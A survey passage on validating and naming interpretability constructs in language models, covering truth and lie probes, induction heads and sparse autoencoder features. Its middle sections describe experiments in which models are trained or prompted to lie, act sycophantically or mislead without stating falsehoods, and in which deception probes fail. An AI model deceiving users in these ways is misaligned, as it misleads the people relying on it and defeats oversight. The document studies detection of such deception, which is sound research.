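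Even psychologists run checks like these less often than they should. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. For language models, *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* notes that researchers often validate lie detectors on datasets closely related to the training data. Agreement between such similar datasets provides weak convergent evidence and no discriminant evidence.

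### The search for a model's knowledge

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. They wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false and people can't check the answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

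1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both texts. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising this loss:

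loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving two probabilities near 0.5. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The CCS probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers into UnifiedQA's prompts, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe's stayed above 80%. They described the method as finding "latent knowledge", assuming that few other features would be consistent in this way.

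Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the loss just as well by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that contain the word "cat", and the reverse for the rest. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

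The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They prompted the model Chinchilla to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Many of the CCS probes learned to identify the added word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

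In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a person named Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This result is less clear because the prompt also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, so the model might have had reason to agree with her. That objection doesn't apply to "Banana" and "Shed".

Farquhar and colleagues also note that a simpler method with no consistency requirement performed 97 to 98% as well as CCS in the original experiments, so the requirement apparently contributed very little. They conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature may be knowledge on some datasets, but the methods give no reason to expect it.

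Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, using plain statements and their negations. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one, so it was mostly detecting negation.

Probes trained with labels also failed on negation. One scored 82.6% on scientific facts but 40.8%, worse than guessing, on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts only to 52.6%.

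More training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that consistency could ever distinguish truth from other properties. A probe for whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" would be as consistent as a probe for truth, because the probability that a statement has that property and the probability that it doesn't also add up to 1.

Levinstein and Herrmann set a higher standard for the name "belief". A pattern in a model should count as a belief only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can sometimes be wrong. (The first two conditions match the lower steps in the ladder of claims for first names.) Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts contain information from the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Levinstein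 and Herrmann consider it an open empirical question whether models have beliefs.

### Truth and deception probes since 2025

Later results give the name "truth" more support, but only under certain conditions. Many of them use AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always scores false statements above true ones has 0.

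*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, but those from the middle layers worked well. A probe's name should therefore include its layer, since the same training data can produce a probe that detects truth at one layer and something else at another.

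A probe named for truth may also detect only some kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all these types together worked on every one, so a narrow probe's failure is not evidence that the model lacks a general representation of truth. The researchers also found that the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying further from those of the other types, so a name that fits a probe on the base model may not fit on the assistant.

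Deception probes have had uneven results. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites work from 2025 in which probes detected strategic deception with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. In another study, the average AUROC was only 0.376 after models had gone through reinforcement learning. Jayabahu shows that a score below 0.5 may occur because the probe doesn't detect what its name implies, rather than because the model has learned to hide the truth.

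Jayabahu used a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally but falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on ally rounds could therefore be called a "truth" probe or a "required answer" probe, and no amount of ally data would show which name is right. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the true bit and the required answer are always opposite, so a probe that scores 0.1 as a truth probe must score 0.9 as a required-answer probe.

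Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied in every rival round tested. In the final layer, a probe trained on ally rounds had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in rival rounds. A probe trained on both kinds of round had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the truth.

The second probe also had about twice as much training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the required answer. And because the prompt stated the secret bit, the probe may have detected a stored copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the failures in other studies.

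Another of Jayabahu's experiments resembles Regnault's comparison of thermometers. It used two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, one retrained for a particular version of the prompt and the other not. Both were perfect on new ally rounds, but on the same rival rounds their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. Passing the usual validation test did not ensure that the two probes measured the same thing.

Role-play is another way to separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The same-character comparison is a discriminant check, because a probe cannot succeed at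 it by detecting which character is speaking.

Most of these studies tell the model to lie or to play a part. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and used their written reasoning to check what they believed. When 31 models were instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. Both activation probes did much worse on the specially trained models. A detector that read the models' reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy on them, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning showed their beliefs. "Prompted-lie probe" is therefore a safer name for the activation probes than "lie probe".

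Even a perfect lie probe wouldn't be a deception probe, because it would miss deception that involves no false statements. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead people in this way. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the name "deception probe" covers behaviour that the labels leave out.

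### Harmfulness and refusal

Models trained for safety normally refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal coincide in ordinary examples, much as truth and the required answer do in Jayabahu's ally rounds. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in models' activations, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Changing activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful. Changing them along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without reversing its judgement of harmfulness. This is stronger evidence for using two names than in Jayabahu's game, because it shows that the directions affect the model differently,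 not just that a probe can tell two labels apart.

A low reading on a refusal probe suggests that the model is not about to refuse, but the model may still represent the request as harmful. Later work such as *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, and tries to link them more closely through further training.

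## Splitting, merging and replacing names

Few names get as clear a test as "harmfulness" and "refusal" did. Since the term "induction head" appeared in 2021, researchers have redefined it, split it, and applied it to heads that do something else. Its history shows what kind of evidence each revision needs.

### How induction heads got their name

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the term for something they found in very small transformers with only two layers. In a text that contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the mechanism has three steps:

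1. At "Lovelace", a previous-token head in the earlier layer copies in information about the word before. The activation there now also records "preceded by Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head puts most of its weight on positions that record "preceded by Ada", which here means "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next word.

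Researchers write this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The pattern holds for almost any A and B, so the head doesn't depend on memorised phrases. The name comes from inductive reasoning, which here means inferring that B will probably follow A again because it did last time.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, admitted that earlier work had used "induction head" vaguely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Tracing the mechanism in large models was too hard, so they redefined the term by a head's behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must do two things, which *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls prefix matching and copying. It must find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that came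 next (prefix matching), then raise the probability of that next token (copying). They used random tokens because in ordinary text a head might attend to a word that merely fits well, and would look like an induction head without being one.

Many later studies measure only the first property. They give the model a random sequence twice and calculate

induction score = average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy

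In the sequence "k m p k m p", the score counts the head's attention weight from the second "k" to the first "m", and from the second "m" to the first "p". The score ranges from 0 to 1.

Olsson and colleagues also made a much bigger claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

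where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the score is −0.4. They suggested that in large models the same heads perform a looser version of the pattern, in which A only has to resemble an earlier token. Such a head could help with translation by finding a similar word in the other language.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports evidence from 34 models. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time also shifted the improvement. The paper rates its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

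### Token heads and concept heads

Researchers should split a name that covers two behaviors, such as copying and translation, when they can disrupt each without disrupting the other. Finding attention heads whose removal harms translation but not copying isn't enough, because translation may just be the harder task and fail first. Researchers also need to find other heads whose removal harms copying but not translation.

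Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They doubted that a head copying one token at a time could translate, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. So they looked for heads that copy whole words, using words such as "waxwing", which a model might split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing".

In the prompts, a random sequence led up to "waxwing" and then repeated. The researchers took one head's output at the token just before the second "waxwing", inserted it into a prompt that lacked the first one, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", the word's second token. A head that copies single tokens should affect only the first token, "w", so a head that affects "ax" is probably carrying the whole word. A second score used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

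In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the heads with the highest scores on the two measures barely overlapped, and the scores were not correlated. Feucht and colleagues called the two types concept and token induction heads. They then removed each type from Llama-2-7b, by replacing the heads' outputs with their average outputs on other text:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
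|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Still works | Gets worse |
| Copying English words | Still works | Still works |

The model can still copy English words in both cases. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8b, given a Python loop, wrote shorter code that did the same thing.

This supports a split and counts against the suggestion that token-copying heads also translate. The separation is imperfect, though. Removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for single-token words. One head in Llama-2-7b had the third-highest token score but also attended to the ends of words. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token scores earlier in training. "Token" and "concept" therefore work better as qualifiers on "induction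 head" than as two unrelated names. Readers of older papers can then usually assume "token", since that is what the standard score measures.

### Function-vector heads

A model given the prompt "small: big, early: late, full:" will usually continue with "empty". In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues found that the outputs of certain heads on such prompts add up to a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the same task.

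To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The more this raises the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the top 2% of heads on the function-vector score with the top 2% on the induction score in 12 models. The two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. This separation depends on the cut-off. In most models, the function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, which is outside the top 2% but still far above average. In a model with 1,024 heads, they would rank roughly between 50th and 100th for induction, and the top 2% would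 include only about 20 heads.

This correlation probably misled earlier researchers. Removing the top induction heads lowers a model's few-shot accuracy (its accuracy after a few worked examples). But when Yin and Steinhardt spared any induction head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as it did when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

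Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. So each type can be disrupted without the other, and the split passes the test in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either type had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. The experiment also excluded heads that score high on both measures, so it can't show which role those heads play.

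The dispute was partly about another name, "in-context learning", which referred both to few-shot accuracy and to the drop in loss over a long text. The two depend on different heads. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the drop in loss "token-loss difference". This narrows the original claim without refuting it.

The choice of task matters too. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads reduced two models to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. By contrast, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that induction circuits are less closely linked than expected to the emergence of abstractive in-context learning, which requires more than copying from the context.

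A head's name can also become inaccurate during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They never observed the reverse. A name for such a head should therefore include the training checkpoint it is based on.

### A possible merger

Two names should be merged when they refer to the same members and intervening on those members has the same effects. The best candidate for merging is a newer kind of induction head.

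Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two groups of three tokens and an unfinished third group. The groups followed either an ABA rule, as in "cup lamp cup" and "tree blue tree", or an ABB rule. The tokens were arbitrary and changed from group to group, so the model couldn't solve the task by copying what had followed the same token earlier.

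They proposed that three types of head work in sequence. Heads in early layers convert each token to a variable, A or B. Heads in middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in later layers find the token that matches it. They called the middle type "symbolic induction heads" and said they were using "induction" in a wider sense, to mean any prediction based on what tends to follow what in the context.

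The symbolic score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the standard induction score (less than 2% shared variance) but 0.82 with the function-vector score (67%). Yang and colleagues concluded that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads. The heads were therefore already named "function-vector heads", and a reader who took "symbolic induction head" to mean a kind of standard induction head would be mostly wrong.

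Still, it's too early to merge the names. Yang and colleagues calculated both scores on the same ABA and ABB tasks, so some of the agreement may come from the tasks. Campbell and Fiske had the same worry about measuring two traits by one method. A correlation across all heads can also be hard to interpret because most heads score low on everything, which is why Yin and Steinhardt focused on the top heads. Removing the symbolic induction heads quickly destroyed the model's ability to complete the patterns, but Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the model also lost the ability to produce antonyms.

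A better test would be to calculate function-vector scores on antonyms and translation, see whether the same heads score highest, and remove them to see whether all the abilities fail together. If they do, "function-vector head" is the better name to keep because it is older and covers more tasks. "Symbolic induction" could remain as a hypothesis about how those heads compute their output.

### Who counts as an induction head in GPT-2

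Researchers can also disagree about which heads a name covers without disagreeing about what it means. The best-documented example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They identified 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes:

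- Previous-token heads, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer later heads away from "John".
- Name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence.
- Negative name movers lower the probability of the name that the name movers promote.
- Backup name movers take over when researchers remove the name movers.

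Four of the 26 heads were induction heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) recalculated the induction scores and revised the list. "L5H8" means head 8 in layer 5.

| Head | Induction score | Name in 2022 | Name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L5H1 | 0.936 | None | Induction head |
| L5H5 | 0.927 | Induction head | Induction head |
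| L6H9 | 0.925 | Induction head | Induction head |
| L7H10 | 0.914 | None | Induction head |
| L7H2 | 0.849 | None | Induction head |
| L10H1 | 0.474 | Backup name mover | Backup name mover |
| L9H9 | 0.458 | Name mover | Name mover |
| L9H6 | 0.437 | Name mover | Name mover |
| L5H0 | 0.425 | None | Induction head |
| L10H7 | 0.367 | Negative name mover | Negative name mover |
| L5H8, L5H9 | Below 0.367 | Induction head | None |

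Only two of the original four heads kept the name "induction head". Yamagiwa and colleagues gave it to every head in the top ten that didn't already have another name. As a result, L5H0 is called an induction head, while three heads with higher scores are not, because they already had other names. A cut-off in the wide gap between scores of 0.849 and 0.474 would have been easier to defend and would have left five induction heads.

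The scores look dependable. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) also calculated them in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, and got 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90 for L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10, and 0.45 and 0.44 for L9H9 and L9H6. The two sets differ by less than 0.02, so on these heads the induction score passes something like Regnault's test for thermometers, which requires instruments of the same type to agree. The disagreement about membership comes from the cut-off and from what each team wanted the name for.

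Wang and colleagues looked for heads that help with sentences about John and Mary, while Yamagiwa and colleagues scored heads using random tokens. L5H8 may well help with the sentences and still score low on random tokens, so the new list doesn't show that the old one was wrong about the task. Conversely, L7H10 has a very high induction score but isn't in the circuit.

Adler and colleagues used a different method and got yet another list. They predicted each head's output from its average attention between types of token, then ranked all 144 heads by how much their real output differed from the prediction. The top twenty included L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 but not L5H1, even though L5H1 has the highest induction score in the table above and responded more strongly than any other head when a text repeated.

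The same ranking led Adler and colleagues to add two names. They called five heads "position movers" because 90 to 99% of the variation in their output for a given type of token lay in the directions GPT-2 uses to represent position. They called four heads "content movers" on much weaker evidence. One seems to move a document's topic, one completes phrases about degree, one tracks lists and parallel constructions, and one handles comparisons such as "as … as one can". Adler and colleagues don't claim these descriptions are complete. The jobs have little in common, so "content mover" is best treated as a placeholder.

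Old names for heads can stay in use after the measurements behind them are out of date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 gives L5H8 as a standard example of an induction head. The answer also credits the circuit to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. Researchers who let a model name heads from memory may get back the list Wang and colleagues published in 2022.

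### From "negative name mover" to "copy suppression"

A name should be replaced when the function it describes turns out to be a special case of a wider one. L10H7 was called a "negative name mover" because it lowers the probability of the correct answer, "Mary". This seemed an odd thing for a head to do.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained the head's behaviour in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that appearance and makes the word less likely. In the sentence about John and Mary, the word is "Mary", but it doesn't have to be a name. Cody Rushing, a member of the team, found copy suppression independently while studying backup behaviour. Because both lines of work led to the same function, together they are better evidence for the new name than either alone.

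Copy suppression would also explain why L10H7 is in the top ten for induction. When random tokens repeat, the induction heads make the next token likely, and L10H7 then attends to that token's earlier appearance and lowers its probability. The induction score measures only where a head attends, so L10H7 scores high even though it does nearly the opposite of what an induction head does. Olsson and colleagues' full definition also requires copying, so it would exclude L10H7.

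A new name for a wider function should imply predictions that the old name didn't. If "copy suppression" is the right name for L10H7, the head should also suppress repeated words for objects or places, which researchers can test. If it suppressed only names, "negative name mover" would be the better description. Yamagiwa and colleagues still use the old name, which is accurate enough for annotating this one circuit but would mislead someone studying the head on ordinary text.

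### When another name is worth having

The disruption test can justify too many splits. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 much smaller units. They labelled some of these units "induction for last names", "induction in Italian" and "induction after 'and'/'with'". If researchers could disrupt each of these units separately, the test would let them name each one as a new type of induction head.

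Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to limit this, based on how much information a set of concepts takes to describe. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. For a division into two parts, the cost of describing them separately is roughly

excess information = K(part 1) + K(part 2) − K(whole)

The excess is close to zero if the parts have nothing in common, and large if they share a lot, because the two descriptions then repeat the shared content. The ancient Greeks named the morning star and the evening star separately before they recognised them as one object, now called Venus. Separate accounts of their movements would describe much of the same orbit twice.

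Hu's theory is about concepts in general, but a simplified version works for attention heads. Suppose a researcher has answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 20 heads, such as whether removing the head harms translation. Ten heads share one pattern of answers, and the other ten share another.

- With one name, the researcher lists six answers for each head, which takes 6 × 20 = 120 bits.
- With two names, the researcher writes down each pattern once (12 bits) and uses one bit per head to assign a name (20 bits), for a total of 32.
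- With three names, made by dividing the concept heads into "French" and "German" ones that have the same six answers, the patterns take 18 bits. Assigning names takes one bit for each token head and two for each concept head, or 30 bits. The total is 48.

The first split saves 88 bits, and the second adds 16 without predicting anything new. By the same reasoning, "induction head" plus a note of the words it handles is better than a separate type for each word.

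There is no general method for calculating K. Researchers can find a shorter description but can't prove that it is the shortest, so they can only compare proposed namings. The result also depends on which questions they include. If the list had a question about French alone, and the answer differed between the "French" and "German" heads, the third name might be worth the extra length.

### When the rules conflict

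Function-vector heads and induction heads have correlated scores but separable effects. Whether to keep two names should usually depend on the effects, because the amount of overlap between the two groups depends on an arbitrary score cut-off. A head can have more than one function, so one that scores high on both measures can have both names, with both scores reported.

For symbolic induction heads, the two names seem to cover the same heads, but nobody has compared the heads' effects across enough tasks. It is safer to keep both names for now and note that they may refer to the same heads. Keeping a duplicate name causes some repetition, but if researchers merge the names and later find a difference, readers may have to go back to each paper's methods to learn which heads it studied.

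L5H8's role in one task conflicts with its general behaviour. It can be an "induction head in the indirect-object circuit" without being a "head with an induction score above 0.5". These are different claims, so neither name has to replace the other, but it is a mistake to shorten both to "induction head".

If a split passes the disruption test but fails the compression test, as "induction in Italian" might, a qualifier on the existing name is enough. It preserves the distinction, and results about induction heads in general still apply unless someone shows otherwise.

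Widening the meaning of a familiar word is riskier than adding a qualifier. Yang and colleagues' wider sense of "induction" is reasonable, and they explain it. But if other researchers adopt it without the explanation, "we removed the induction heads" could refer to either of two nearly unrelated sets of heads in the same model.

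## When the unit itself turns out to be unstable

An attention head is part of a model's architecture, so two researchers who disagree about what L5H8 in GPT-2 does are still describing the same head. Features and circuits are products of an analysis, and a second analysis of the same model can produce different ones. If that happens often, researchers have to ask whether "feature" refers to a definite part of the model before they argue about what to call a particular feature.

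### From neurons to dictionaries

In early work on image models, a feature was something that a single neuron seemed to detect. Williams and colleagues give red and vertical edges as examples. This definition failed for neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as the one for cat faces and car fronts. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active in academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

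In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the word "feature" to directions instead of neurons and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find them. They got more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Many of these were much easier to label than the neurons, but what counted as a feature now depended on the SAE size that researchers chose, whereas the network fixes the number of neurons in a layer.

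The choice matters because of feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. In a larger SAE, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with separate features for words starting with "L" and with "l", and these words are easy to understand as either one group or two.

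### Features with gaps

Absorption is a worse problem, because the label looks right and nothing marks the exceptions. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The direction of the "short" feature included a small "starts with S" component. Removing the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other feature. When the researchers first took the S component out of the "short" feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

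The toy model shows why this happens. Its SAE rewrote the activation at "keys", (7, 1), as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) for plurality plus 5 × (0.8, −0.6) for keys as objects. A different SAE could have a single item that points along (7, 1) and use it alone. It would then need one active item instead of two, and a total activation of 7.07 instead of 10. SAE training favours fewer active items and lower total activation, so it favours the version in which the "plural nouns" item is inactive on "keys".

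The gap comes from the SAE. The model's activation at "keys" hasn't changed and still contains the plural direction, so narrowing the label to "plural nouns except 'keys'" would be the wrong revision. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, therefore change the instrument. They prove that the usual sparsity rules favour absorption because they look at one activation at a time, and they add a penalty that looks across a batch. In a simplified version, the penalty for each item is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. Suppose a batch has four plural nouns, each with a plural strength of 5, and only "keys" also needs the object item:

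- With separate items, the penalty is √(4 × 25) + √25 = 15.
- With full absorption, it is √(3 × 25) + √50 ≈ 15.7.

Full absorption now incurs a larger penalty, but partial absorption can still reduce it. In this batch, the penalty is lowest when about 37% of the plural signal for "keys" moves to the other item. With 99 other plural nouns instead of three, that share falls to about 9%. The method should therefore work best for general features that are much more common than the specific ones absorbing them. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 absorption pairs in their own SAEs and found that their mathematical condition for the penalty to work held in 88.1% of them.

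### Is there a standard list of features?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). If every SAE imperfectly recovered the same set, researchers could treat splitting and absorption as errors and correct them.

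"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by adding features to it from a larger one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructed activations more accurately, it had been missing information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", while an SAE with 768 had nothing similar. When the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

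Larger SAEs had a different problem, which was that one item could stand for a combination of simpler features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six items and activate two for a blue square. A larger one can use nine items, one for each combination, and activate only one. This is sparser, but "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It broke an "Albert Einstein" item into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E.

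This is good evidence that the item shares structure with other items, but weaker evidence that it is only a combination. The second SAE accounted for 55% of the variation in the first one's directions. Paul Ehrlich was also a famous German scientist whose name starts with E, so whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the part the second SAE didn't account for.

The completeness result also has a more hopeful reading, since a short list can be incomplete and still be a correct beginning of a longer one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from one fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more and more of that list, starting with the most common features. Their example is someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The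 word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree somewhere else, so a good vocabulary ends up with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

The proof doesn't show that the list exists, but it gives predictions. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 items on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-item SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. A feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the SAE grew, as expected from splitting, and then recovered at the largest sizes.

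The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 active items, as many as the largest. This may explain part of the disagreement, since the GPT-2 SAEs in Leask and colleagues' study averaged only 35 to 44 active items at every size. However, nobody has shown the same persistence in the internal layers of a model that writes text, and the theory does not explain the other 30% of directions.

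### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the same size on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger.

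Features without a partner can still have good labels. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The closest feature in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 with it. A researcher with just the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a much larger experiment, with 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the larger experiment's matching rule ignored the encoder. Removing stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable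 ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones.

More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Recurrence alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer an SAE. The same error, such as a gap caused by absorption, could also recur in every run.

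Researchers may have to trade one kind of instability for another when they choose how many items can be active. Peng and colleagues had less trouble with splitting when they raised this number, but in GPT-2, raising it from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between runs when they allowed more active items.

Standard tests may not reveal either kind of instability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 29% of its features strictly matched features in the reference. When the training data was cut to 5 million tokens, the share of matching features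 was 2%.

### Subspaces and curved shapes

The unstable features in GPT-2 rarely reappeared individually, but their directions in one run spanned a subspace that also accounted well for the unstable directions in other runs. A subspace is a flat region, such as a plane in a three-dimensional room, and many different sets of directions can span the same plane.

The researchers checked this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They put 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

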